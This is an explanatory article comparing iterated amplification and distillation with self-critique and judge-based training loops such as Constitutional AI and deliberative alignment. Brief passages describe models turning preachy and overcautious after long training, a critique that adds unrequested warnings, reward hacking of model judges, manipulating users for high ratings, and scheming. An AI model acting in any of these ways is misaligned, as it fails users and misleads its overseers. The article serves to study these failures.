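# Judge-and-refine training loops as a practical form of iterated amplification and distillation

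## What is iterated amplification and distillation, and why was it thought to be safe?

Iterated amplification and distillation is a scheme for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither do nor check unaided. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described it in blog posts and a 2018 paper. It alternates two steps. Amplification uses extra computation, extra copies of a model and human direction to get better answers than the model gives alone. Distillation then trains the model to give answers of that quality on its own. The next round starts from the improved model. Christiano hoped that a model trained this way could become far more capable than any person while still trying to do what people want.

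The scheme is newly relevant because developers now train many language models on the models' own outputs, which a model first criticises, revises and judges. These judge-and-refine loops have the same outline as Christiano's proposal. Whether the argument for its safety also applies to them depends on the premises of that argument.

### Where a training signal comes from

Training needs some way to tell good performance from bad. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go. A person can label an image or judge whether a car is driving well. They call some other tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, managing the security of a large computer network or designing a city's transit system. One person cannot do such a task or take in enough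 of it to grade an attempt. Waiting for the outcome would work in principle, but for a transit system the evidence would take about ten years to arrive.

One standard way to improve a model is fine-tuning, which continues its training on a chosen set of examples so that it learns to reproduce them. Another is reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When no program can compute the score, developers often collect preference pairs, each with two answers to the same question and a record of which one a judge preferred. They then train a second model, called a reward model, on many such pairs to predict the judge's preferences, and use its predictions as the score.

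All of this assumes a judge who can recognize a good answer. Without one, developers usually rely on a proxy, which is something easy to measure that tends to correlate with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system optimized hard enough for reported satisfaction may learn to maintain false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

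Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), describes a trade-off between ability and safety. "Broad" training rewards a system for the eventual consequences of its actions. The system can then discover strategies no human would think of, but in practice it will pursue a proxy, and optimizing even a nearly right proxy could be disastrous. "Narrow" training has the system copy an expert, or rewards it step by step for choices that a person finds reasonable. This keeps the system close to known human behaviour, which lowers the risk but also limits its ability. Christiano proposes using only narrow training, repeated with a slightly better expert each time.

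### The scheme step by step

The closest working example when Christiano wrote was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's DeepMind that learned without any human games. Its network guesses good moves and estimates who will win. In the amplification step, the program uses the network to guide 1,600 steps of search through possible continuations, and chooses a better move than the network's first guess. In the distillation step, the network trains to predict what the search decided. A better network improves the next search, so *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) describes the network as chasing a moving target.

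For tasks without a board or rules, a person directs the search instead. Christiano and colleagues call the human expert H and the policy (the model in training) X. Amplify^H(X) is the system in which H works on a problem with help from several copies of X. In their version, H receives a question, then thinks of a useful subquestion and gets an answer to it from X. After repeating this step a fixed number of times, H writes a final answer. X is trained to predict that answer from the original question alone. The assisted human is the overseer, who provides the training signal for the next version of the model.

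Cotra writes A for the model and compresses the procedure into a few lines:

```
A ← random initialisation
repeat:
    A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

The process can start from a random model because H can ignore its useless help and answer alone. In the first round, the model therefore learns to copy H on questions simple enough for one person to answer.

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues break down the question of which of two transit designs is better. If X can so far answer only small factual questions, H gets little help in the first round from splitting the question into usefulness, total cost and possible risks, because X cannot handle any of those yet. But the same round also trains X on these parts as separate questions. To compare total costs, H asks copies of X what comparable projects cost to build, what upkeep they needed and what interest the debt would carry, and then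 decides how to weigh costs now against costs later. X trains on the finished answer until it can compare total costs in one step, and it learns to compare usefulness and risk in the same way.

In the second round, H returns to the main question. The copies of X now send back usable comparisons, and H only has to weigh them against each other. X trains on H's judgement too. It can then immediately make a judgement that previously took H and a group of helpers many steps, and it has also learned something about how H trades off money against convenience.

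The team that X imitates grows with each round. If H asks k subquestions every time, X imitates H alone after one round, H with k copies of H as helpers after two, and a team of 1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1) copies of H after n. With two subquestions and ten rounds, that makes 1,023 copies. No real model could reproduce a team that large exactly, and Christiano and colleagues put "approximates" in quotation marks for this or a similar reason. They also expect X to find its own shortcuts, since the hierarchy of subquestions is used only to produce training data and is then discarded.

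Each distillation step loses some ability, so a round is worth running only if amplification adds more than distillation takes away, according to *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), a long explainer on which Christiano commented. Christiano and colleagues point out that amplification can help even when the collaboration is wasteful, since X can still learn from ten copies that do only ten per cent better than one. The copies can also work one after another, and they don't have the office politics of a human team.

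### The 2018 experiment

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tried the scheme on five small problems with known solutions, which they treated as unknown. A hand-written program took the human's place as H and split each question into easier ones.

| Task | What X had to answer | Decompositions requested from H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an element ends up after up to 63 applications of a permutation | 7,000 |
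| Expression evaluation | The value of one variable in a chain of 64 assignments | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which tree in a forest contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links | 24,000 |

Permutation powering shows the mechanism most plainly. A permutation σ shuffles a set of elements, and σ^k(x) is the place where x ends up after k shuffles. The program used two identities: σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)) for even powers, and σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x))) for odd ones. H could look up a single shuffle, so it could compute second and third powers without X. Once X had learned those, the assisted system could reach powers 4 to 7. To find σ^7(x), it queried X for σ^3(x), queried X again for σ^3 of the result, and looked up one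 more shuffle. Three further doublings brought it to powers 32 to 63.

To reduce the expert's workload, the researchers added a second model, H′, that learned to predict H's decisions. Four processes ran in parallel. The first recorded how H split questions and combined answers, the second trained H′ on those records, the third had H′ and X answer new questions together, and the fourth trained X on their answers. Because X kept changing, H′ kept receiving new kinds of subanswers, so it needed new examples from H throughout training.

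X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, using roughly twice the computation per question. The expert had to supply far less, between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions depending on the task, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Accuracy fell slightly from one level to the next. On permutation powering, X was always less accurate than the assisted system it was imitating, and the assisted system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level below, because it needed several correct subanswers to produce one correct answer.

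Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was simplified in four ways. A program replaced the human, so the experiment did not test whether people can break down interesting real tasks. The problems had computable answers, which made progress easy to measure, but the tasks the method is intended for lack such answers. X learned by imitation, whereas they suspected that many serious applications would learn a reward function from the assisted system and train X to maximise it. Finally, they had a ready-made set of practice questions, but a realistic project would have to construct one broad enough to cover every subquestion that might come up.

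The experiment did show that the process can be stable: a model can train on targets it helped produce, without an answer key, and still learn the correct answers. But the identities used to break down permutation problems are true, so correct subanswers guarantee a correct answer. There is no such guarantee when a person breaks down a transit plan. The experiment also has little bearing on safety, because a program that splits up permutations has no intentions that training could preserve or remove.

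### Why the human stays in every round

AlphaGo Zero belongs to a family of methods called expert iteration, in which a system repeatedly generates many candidate answers, keeps or improves the best, and trains the model to imitate them. In Go, the rules define what counts as best, because even a simulated game between two bad players ends with a winner. The rules are an external objective, meaning a standard of success fixed outside the training loop.

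Christiano's scheme has no outside measure of a good answer to a question about transit, and Christiano and colleagues name this as the key difference from expert iteration. The standard exists only in how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies, which takes judgements of fact and of value. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short public account of the same work, describes iterated amplification as building a training signal from scratch, whereas expert iteration reinforces one that already exists. This assumes that a person can identify the smaller components of a large task and can do the very smallest ones, such as deciding whether a single line in a log file is suspicious.

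The human therefore has to take part in every round, though the work changes. Early on H answers questions, and later H mostly coordinates copies of X that know more than H does about each part. Christiano and colleagues expect that a very sophisticated X might even choose the subquestions. In their implementation H′ already made most of the individual decisions, so H has to keep supplying new decisions, but these can be a small share of the total. If H stopped, X would be training on its own answers and on an increasingly outdated H′, with nothing to correct either.

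The lack of a score is a drawback of iterated amplification. In the discussion under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a reader argued that the win or loss at the end of each game keeps the Go program from drifting away from reality. The reply, evidently from Christiano, agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense better grounded and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general, and gave this as one reason for the experiments.

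The intended advantage of iterated amplification and distillation is safety. Conventionally, a designer writes down a reward and trains a system to maximise it, so any mistake in the reward becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more capable. With this method, X should learn the goal and the competence together, from the same human decisions.

### The safety argument

"Aligned" has a modest meaning in this argument. In his comments on the 2020 explainer, Christiano says his goal is a system that tries to do what its users want and never tries to do something catastrophic. Such a system can still make mistakes. An assistant told to paint a wall is aligned if it tries to choose the colour its user would like, even if it picks the wrong blue.

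The argument works like mathematical induction. The base case is a first model that only imitates H, and so should share H's acceptable aims. The inductive step is that if the current model is aligned, then H working with copies of it is aligned, and so is the new model trained on what they produce. If both parts hold, every later model is aligned, however capable it has become.

Cotra describes the first model as a nearly human-level assistant. A reader called this misleading and cited a discussion in which Christiano said he would probably correct it. The 2018 experiment, which began with a random X, shows that the induction can start from a much less capable model. The base case requires the first useful behaviour to come from a person.

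Cotra lists three properties that seem necessary for the whole to work, though probably not sufficient:

- Distillation robustly preserves alignment. Given an aligned overseer, narrow training can produce a much faster model that behaves as the overseer would have, without new and unwanted aims and without losing important parts of what the overseer values.
- Amplification robustly preserves alignment. Given an aligned model, there is some way of calling it many times that reliably avoids bringing in unwanted aims.
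- At least some human experts can go on amplifying without limit. Above some threshold of general ability, a person with enough time, memory and similarly able assistants could eventually solve anything that an arbitrarily intelligent system could.

The third property concerns capability. If it does not hold, the scheme stalls at some level of difficulty, but that would not by itself make anything dangerous. The safety claim depends on the other two properties.

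Amplification was thought to be safe partly because its parts are ordinary. Each copy of the model does a small job much as a human assistant would, and H decides what to do with the results. Not every way of making a model more capable works like this. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* rules out using AlphaGo Zero's tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world, because that would not preserve alignment. Christiano thinks that letting a well-meaning policy "think longer" might make it both smarter and more aligned. The ideal limit is a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, without end. If that imaginary organisation would be both wise and well-meaning, there is some reason to expect the same of a model that approximates it.

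However, large organisations have more chances to go wrong. Suppose that each of 1,023 copies independently has a one in a thousand chance of acting badly, and that one bad copy can ruin the result. The chance of failure is then about 64 per cent. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* describes a remedy called reliability amplification, in which several copies do each job and check one another. A majority vote among three copies would reduce the chance of failure to about 0.3 per cent. Voting doesn't help when an input misleads every copy in the same way. For such inputs, Christiano proposed breaking information up so that no copy sees enough of a harmful input to be misled, on the assumption that these inputs are rare and complex.

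Distillation was thought to be safe because the overseer should be stronger than the model it trains. In ordinary training with human feedback, a person may have to grade a model that understands the task better than they do. In iterated amplification and distillation, the overseer is H working with many copies of the previous model, and the new model has to improve on only one of those copies. If the overseer can see how the new model reached an answer, it has a fair chance of noticing when the answer is bad, or good but given for bad reasons. This assumes that many weak systems working together can oversee a stronger one. Safety may also depend on whether the new model is trained to copy the overseer or rewarded for answers the overseer approves of. One of Cotra's readers thought only the copying version was safe.

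The induction works only if both properties hold robustly, because a small loss of alignment in each round would add up over many. Safety researchers also dispute whether any definition of "aligned" is strong enough to be useful while describing a property that each round can preserve. Cotra calls the scheme a template, to be completed with amplification and distillation procedures that nobody yet had. In a 2017 post, which a reader quotes in the discussion under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano himself put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art reinforcement learning agents at "perhaps as high as 50%".

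## What happens in one round of a judge-and-refine loop?

In one round of a judge-and-refine loop, a model drafts answers to a set of prompts, then criticises and revises them. A judge decides which versions to train on, and the training produces a slightly different model. Developers merge or skip some of these steps, and the judge may be the same model, a copy of it or a separate one.

### One prompt, step by step

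Suppose a user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" The texts and scores below are made up for illustration.

| Step | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Draft | Yes, that's fine. Take it with food so that it doesn't upset your stomach. |
| Critique | The answer is unsafe for many people. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and with some common tablets it can harm the kidneys. The draft mentions neither risk and offers no alternative. |
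| First revision | Ask a pharmacist first. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and with some tablets, such as ACE inhibitors and diuretics, it can harm the kidneys. Paracetamol is usually a safer choice for occasional pain. |

The training program sends the model a question, and the model writes a draft answer. The program then adds an instruction to find faults in the draft, followed by one to rewrite it in light of the critique. The same model can do all three jobs because only the instructions change. When critiquing, the model may notice a mistake it has just made, because it now has a finished answer to look at and a narrower task. Developers often also give it a written standard, such as a list of desired qualities or a rule about harmful advice.

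Next, the judge receives the question and both answers, and either picks one or grades each. In this example, it gives each answer up to ten points for each of five qualities and adds up the points.

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Conciseness | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 32 |
| First revision | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 41 |
| Second revision | 9 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 39 |

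The first revision beats the draft, so it replaces the draft and the model criticises it in turn. This time the model's criticism is that the answer leaves out other kinds of tablet. The second revision adds several, along with a paragraph on doses, and loses to the first by two points. The loop here ends as soon as a revision fails to beat the answer before it, so the program keeps the first revision and moves on to the next prompt.

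The result depends a good deal on which criteria the judge grades. If conciseness had not been one of them, the second revision would have won by 35 to 34, and the model would have gone on adding material. The procedure also doesn't check the medical facts. The 9 for accuracy is only the judge's estimate, and a judge that made the same mistake as the draft might have kept the draft.

The program made seven model calls for this one question: a draft, two critiques, two revisions and two judgements. That extra computation is the amplification half of the round, and the distillation half needs training data.

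### What the model trains on

The simplest way to use the chain is to train the model to imitate an answer from it. The developer fine-tunes the model on the original question paired with the first revision. The training data leaves out the critique and the losing answers, just as it left out the subquestions in Christiano's 2018 experiment.

A preference pair keeps the losing answer as well as the winning one. This chain contains two pairs, with the first revision preferred to both the draft and the second revision. The developer can use such pairs to train a reward model, or can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. Unlike the imitation example, the pairs record that the judge ranked the longer answer lower.

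The judge's scores are a third kind of data. A reward model can learn to predict the totals of 32, 41 and 39 from the question and each answer, and then score new answers from the policy during reinforcement learning. The judge can also score the new answers directly, though this takes more compute. Either way, the policy doesn't have to be trained on the refined text, and it may produce answers that score higher than any the loop produced.

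The developer repeats these steps for thousands of prompts and then updates the model. In another round, the updated model would write the drafts. The judge could stay the same, or the updated model could also serve as the judge.

### Written principles instead of harm labels

The AI company Anthropic developed an early and influential loop of this kind. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without asking people which answers were harmful. The project has some connection to Christiano's scheme. Dario Amodei co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one on the 2018 experiment. Bai and colleagues cite the earlier paper as a proposal for using AI to help supervise AI, and they thank Christiano for discussions.

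Bai and colleagues started with an assistant that Anthropic had trained only on human judgements of helpfulness, so it readily complied with bad requests. When someone asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended a (fictitious) app. The program then prompted it to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and to rewrite the answer to remove it. The revised answer described hacking the wifi as an invasion of privacy and advised against it. For each critique and revision, the program drew one of 16 principles at random. Many of these overlapped, and Bai and colleagues say they chose them ad hoc. The "constitution" consists of these principles and a few worked examples, which were needed because the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision.

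This stage had no judge and no stopping rule, so every prompt got four critiques and four revisions. One published chain begins with advice on stealing from a grocery store. The first revision removes the advice and suggests food banks. The second critique calls that answer perfect, but the program requests more revisions anyway. The fourth critique warns that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though the user hadn't mentioned children. Bai and colleagues found that critiques were often inaccurate, but the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content.

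The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh pre-trained model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, on the revisions from all four steps. To keep the model helpful, they added ordinary helpful answers from the original assistant. They trained the model for one pass over this data.

The fine-tuned model then wrote two new answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate language model, the judge, chose between them according to a principle drawn from a second list of 16. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The program recorded the probability that the judge gave to each answer, so a narrow preference might go into the data as 60 to 40. This worked much better than recording every choice as a certainty.

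In one variant, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing. Its probabilities were then almost always close to 0 or 100 per cent, so Bai and colleagues limited them to between 40 and 60 per cent. Without that limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

A reward model trained on these comparisons and on human comparisons for helpfulness then provided the score for reinforcement learning. Critique and revision produced only the answers to imitate, while the preference data came from comparing pairs of unrevised answers.

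The only human oversight, according to the abstract, was the list of principles. That is true of the harm labels but not of the whole process:

| Ingredient | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Principles | 16 for revising, 16 for comparing | None |
| Answers to harmful prompts, for fine-tuning | None | 4 revisions for each prompt |
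| Prompts asking for ordinary help | 135,296 | None |
| Answers to those prompts, for fine-tuning | None | 2 for each prompt |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | None | 182,831 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | None |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | None | 965,442 |

People also stepped in informally. When Bai and colleagues trained the policy for too long, it became harsh or preachy and attached phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its refusals. Someone had to read these answers and dislike them before the researchers could respond, which they did partly by rewriting some of the principles to discourage overreaction.

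Constitutional AI as published is a single round, because each stage happened once apart from the four revisions. The fine-tuned model wrote one pair of answers for each harmful prompt, the judge compared each pair, and the resulting reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained against it. Reinforcement learning involves many small updates, but the improved policy never produced new revisions or comparisons. Bai and colleagues suggest refreshing the reward model with new AI comparisons as the policy changes. They think this could be fully automated, but they leave it to future work.

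Crowdworkers who talked to the finished models found the new assistant less harmful than one that Anthropic had trained on human harm labels. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. The crowdworkers had instructions to prefer an answer that engaged with the question over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. When Anthropic collected the older human labels, it asked only for the more harmless answer, and Bai and colleagues think those labels probably rewarded evasion.

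### Letting the judge decide when to stop

Four revisions are too many for some prompts and may be too few for others. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues at Meta, 2025) adds a judge to the revision process. One language model, for example Llama 3.3-70B, writes feedback on an answer, revises the answer and then compares the two versions. It grades them on the same five qualities as in the ibuprofen example. If the model prefers the revision, that version becomes the starting point for the next round. Otherwise, the process ends and the earlier answer is kept. The process also stops after ten refinements. The program swaps the order of the two answers because model judges tend to favour an answer for its position.

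In one example, Cayir and colleagues prompt a model for a sentence on what summer means to it. The original answer is only a disclaimer that an AI has no personal experiences. The first revision adds warmth, longer days and outdoor activities, and the second drops the disclaimer and adds nature in full bloom. The third adds the scent of fresh flowers, and the judge rejects it. When they ran the same process without a judge, the sentence kept getting longer.

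The researchers applied the method to about 78,000 questions from Tulu, an open collection of questions and answers for training assistants. For 71 per cent of them, the process made only one or two refinements. The researchers then fine-tuned two Llama models on the last accepted answer to each question. They did not train on the preference pairs in the chains. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on Tulu's original answers. In both versions of AlpacaEval, the score is the percentage of answers that a GPT-4 judge prefers to those of a reference model. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10.

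| Model | Fine-tuned on | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Nothing further | 70.5 | 24.9 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Original answers | 79.3 | 34.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Refined answers | 84.8 | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Nothing further | 85.1 | 39.4 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Original answers | 88.2 | 51.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Refined answers | 90.5 | 54.3 | 8.6 |

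Training on the refined answers helped, but less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract's 19 per cent gain on MT-Bench, a rise from 6.3 to 7.5, is measured against the smaller model with no further training. The gain over the version trained on the original answers is about 9 per cent. The abstract also reports that the new models had a win rate of more than 74 per cent against the versions trained on the original answers, but the detailed results show rates of 62 to 72 per cent, depending on the model and the judge. The rates were highest when Llama 3.3-70B was the judge, perhaps because it was grading models trained on text in its own style. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rates from the next most favourable judge were only one to five points lower.

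Most of these results come from one language model judging another's output. An exception is a small test with known answers, in which the model had to find the acronym for a title. Single attempts were right 74.8 per cent of the time, and refined answers 81.2 per cent.

Cayir and colleagues also tested the judge's consistency by giving it the same pairs ten times each, in random order. It always preferred the first revision to the original answer, but its agreement with its own earlier verdicts fell to 80 per cent within four refinements. Its choice between the final accepted answer and the revision it had rejected was close to random, so the exact stopping point is partly due to chance. That probably matters little if the last few versions are about equally good, but it makes the final preference pair in each chain nearly useless. Cayir and colleagues suggest letting several judges vote.

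The abstract describes a "continuous improvement loop", but the experiment ran for only one round, as Constitutional AI did. If Llama 3.3-70B did the refining, only the larger of the two models learned from its own refinements. The smaller one would have learned from a more capable model, which is a much more familiar method.

### Judging answers without rewriting them

In some newer loops, the model produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or writes several answers to the same prompt, and the judge selects or scores the results. These loops have no separate critique and revision steps.

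OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a loop for its o-series models, which write out a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning) before answering. OpenAI starts with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each safety-related prompt, a program adds the relevant part of OpenAI's written policy, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before it answers. A reward model that can also read the policy then filters the results. OpenAI removes the policy text from the remaining prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers together. Because the model must refer to a policy it can no longer see, it learns the policy's content as well as how to apply it.

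Reinforcement learning follows, and the same reward model scores new answers. According to *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer from BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, the reward model receives the prompt and the final answer at this stage but not the reasoning. The policy therefore gets no direct reward for reasoning that merely looks good.

In an example from OpenAI, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution code to ask how to take untraceable payments for a website so that the police can't find him. The model decodes the message, recognizes that the code is a trick, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

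The blog post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* sums up deliberative alignment as "constitutional AI + chain of thought". OpenAI distinguishes the two methods more sharply. In Constitutional AI, the principles help produce the training labels but the model being trained is never shown them, whereas in deliberative alignment the model learns to include their content in what it writes.

OpenAI compared its o1 model with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that o1 was better at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because GPT-4o differs from o1 in other ways, including that it does not reason at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a later, more ambitious use of the method, which trained versions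 of o3 and o4-mini to reason about a general policy against scheming, which includes deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task.

People wrote the policy but did not write or label the answers. The commentary *On Deliberative Alignment* objects that human checks come only after the training cycles. It argues that if the starting model or the policy has a serious flaw, the loop will reinforce the flaw, and later checks will catch only what people can recognise in the outputs. It considers the method excellent for the narrower job of teaching a well-behaved model a set of rules.

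In these three loops the judge stays the same while the policy trains, but in the loop used by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the judge changes too. Its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on two kinds of task. For mathematics, programming and other work with checkable results, the reward comes from known answers or tests. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 writes several answers and compares them in pairs. Moonshot calls the model that compares them a critic, but it plays the role of the judge.

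The judge works from written rubrics. Three core rubrics cover clear and relevant answers, fluent conversation, and a neutral tone free of flattery. Two stricter ones prohibit opening compliments to the user and any sentence explaining why the answer is good. These two are meant to prevent reward hacking, in which the model writes answers that score well with the judge without serving the user better. Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of request. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but K2 may weigh the rest against its own "internal priors", so the rubrics don't fully determine the reward.

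Moonshot admits that the rubrics may make K2 sound overconfident, because they discourage phrases like "I might be wrong" and favour a single definite answer, even when the question calls for caution. A judge that applied these rubrics perfectly would still teach the policy to overstate its certainty. In the ibuprofen example, the judge might mark down an answer that began by sending the user to a pharmacist.

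K2 first learned to judge from a mix of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept training the judge on K2's attempts at the checkable tasks. The hope is that getting better at telling right from wrong solutions in mathematics will also make the model a better judge of essays. This partly ties the loop to an external objective, but only through other tasks. The policy and its judge develop together, with no clear boundary between rounds.

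### What developers disclose

Moonshot published its core and stricter rubrics in full, but not the rubrics its staff wrote for particular requests. It also doesn't say how the pairwise verdicts become a numerical reward, how often the judge was updated, or how much of the training relied on it. Moonshot credits the method with improvements in creative writing, reasoning and other areas, but gives no comparison with a version of K2 trained without the self-judged reward. The claim that skill in judging mathematics carries over to essays is therefore plausible but publicly untested.

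OpenAI's public summary of deliberative alignment covers every stage but gives few quantities. It omits the number of prompts, the number of answers the filter rejected and how OpenAI built the reward model with access to the policy. The last omission matters most because the same model both selects the fine-tuning data and supplies the reward. If it misapplies the policy in some consistent way, the error affects both.

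Anthropic's public description of how it trains its recent models is much less specific than the 2022 paper. The June 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5*, which describes the model's training and test results, lists synthetic data among the ingredients of a "proprietary mix". Synthetic data can mean critiques and revisions, but it can also mean rewritten web pages or made-up programming exercises. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions that the model criticised a rule in its Constitution. The company evidently still uses written principles, but that remark doesn't establish whether a model still revises its own answers against them during training, or for how many rounds.

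## Do the parts of the loop correspond to the parts of the scheme?

Judge-and-refine loops share the outline of Christiano's scheme, but only the distillation step matches fully. The largest gaps are in the parts where Christiano's safety argument relies on a person.

| Part | In the scheme | In the loops people run | Match | What the gap affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | The model learns to match a slower system's answers | The same, by imitation or reinforcement learning | Exact | Neither |
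| Direction of amplification | A person chooses each step | Developers write instructions and principles in advance | Partial | Mainly safety |
| Division of the task | Copies of the model answer separate subquestions | A model revises or compares whole answers | Absent | Both |
| Meaning of "better" | Implicit in the person's choices | A judge's verdict, usually under written criteria | Partial | Mainly safety |
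| External objective | None | None for open-ended questions, but known answers or tests for mathematics and code | Exact for open-ended questions, otherwise absent | Mainly capability |
| Number of rounds | As many as keep helping | Often one | Partial | Mainly capability |
| Signal in round two | The person, with copies of the improved model | A fixed judge, or a judge that changes with the model | Partial | Both |

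### Directing and dividing the work

In Christiano's scheme, H reads each reply before choosing the next subquestion. In Constitutional AI, people gave most of their direction before the loop began, by writing the principles. A program then drew one at random for each critique, whether or not it suited the question. The principles bring some human judgement to every answer, but nobody can respond to a strange reply halfway through, which the safety argument for Christiano's scheme assumes H will do.

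The 2018 experiment also involved no person, but its program followed rules that were always correct. An instruction to find anything harmful in an answer is not guaranteed to produce correct judgments.

In the ibuprofen example, the scheme and the loop divide the work differently. Under the scheme, H might ask one copy of the model what ibuprofen does to blood pressure, another which tablets it interacts with, and a third what the alternatives are. H would then write the answer. In the loop, a model writes an answer first and then looks for faults in it. The judge's five criteria look a little like subquestions, but a single model grades all five and has to consider the whole answer to do so.

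This hardly matters for such a small question, but it matters more when the material is too long for one reader. Christiano and colleagues proposed letting H look at small parts of a long document as needed, so that the scheme could cover documents H could never read in full. A loop that revises whole answers works only where the model can recognise a fault in a complete answer. Separate copies also let H compare their replies, and in the 2018 experiment H returned a question mark whenever those replies were inconsistent or inconclusive. A critic that has just read the draft is less independent and may make the same mistake.

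### The standard and the second round

The scheme needs no judge when X learns by imitation, whereas in a judge-and-refine loop a judge compares finished answers and the loop keeps the winner. Christiano and colleagues remark in an appendix that with an external measure of quality, nobody would need to break tasks down, because an AI could search for whatever scored best. A judge-and-refine loop does this kind of search, but uses a model's assessment as the measure. In this respect, it is closer to expert iteration with a fallible scorer than to Christiano's proposal.

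Many loops that developers call self-improvement have an external objective. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for distillation in which teacher and student are the same model, and finds it most powerful where outputs are easy to verify. One of its examples, STaR, trains only on reasoning that reached the correct answer. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes verification by a reward in its definition of self-improvement. *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* objects that existing self-distillation methods still depend heavily on correct answers, feedback from an environment or larger models. Loops with such checks are better grounded than Christiano's scheme, but they provide little evidence about the tasks he designed it for, which have no answer key.

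A recent method comes closer to the scheme on this point. In *Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model solves a competition mathematics problem and then solves it again with its first solution in view. That solution is labelled "a previous attempt" in the prompt, with no indication of whether it is right. Training then brings the model's first attempts closer to the quality of its later ones. It uses no judge or answer key, and the researchers use the key only to measure the results. On five competitions, the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model's first attempts rose from 60.1 to 64.2 per cent.

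Only one of the two parts of the training signal improves as the model does. After each update, the new model writes the reference solutions, but a frozen copy of the original model still turns them into word-by-word guidance. In the scheme, every helper improves between rounds. Christiano and colleagues let the helpers lag slightly by using an average of X over the last 1,000 batches of training data, because early tests suggested that this made training more stable. The frozen copy, however, falls further behind the current model with every round.

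Wu and colleagues also prove a result that shows how much less a round can add without subquestions. If the model learned perfectly from each update, then after n updates of the basic method its first attempt would be as good as attempt n + 1 by the original model. After ten updates, its first attempt would match the original model's eleventh. In Christiano's scheme, ten rounds with two subquestions each represent a team of 1,023 copies of H. An extra training term makes the equivalent number of attempts grow faster, roughly with the square of the number of updates, but their quality still approaches a limit set by the original model's ability to refine its own work. Christiano's scheme has no such limit as long as H can keep dividing tasks usefully, which is a large assumption.

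Repeating the cycle can fail well before any theoretical limit. *ReSAIL* (2026) describes repeated self-distillation of AI agents in a simulated household. Further cycles did not reliably improve performance, and it could collapse.

### Broad and narrow definitions

Whether these gaps disqualify the loops depends on how much of the 2018 design is part of the definition. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives a narrow definition of imitative amplification, the version that learns by imitation. A model M is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M), the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to M. The full proposal adds intermittent oversight, in which Amp(M) also inspects M during training. By this standard, none of the loops qualifies, because no human answers the questions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) likewise lists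 Constitutional AI and iterated amplification as separate proposals, and describes iterated amplification as splitting hard evaluation problems into simpler ones that people can supervise.

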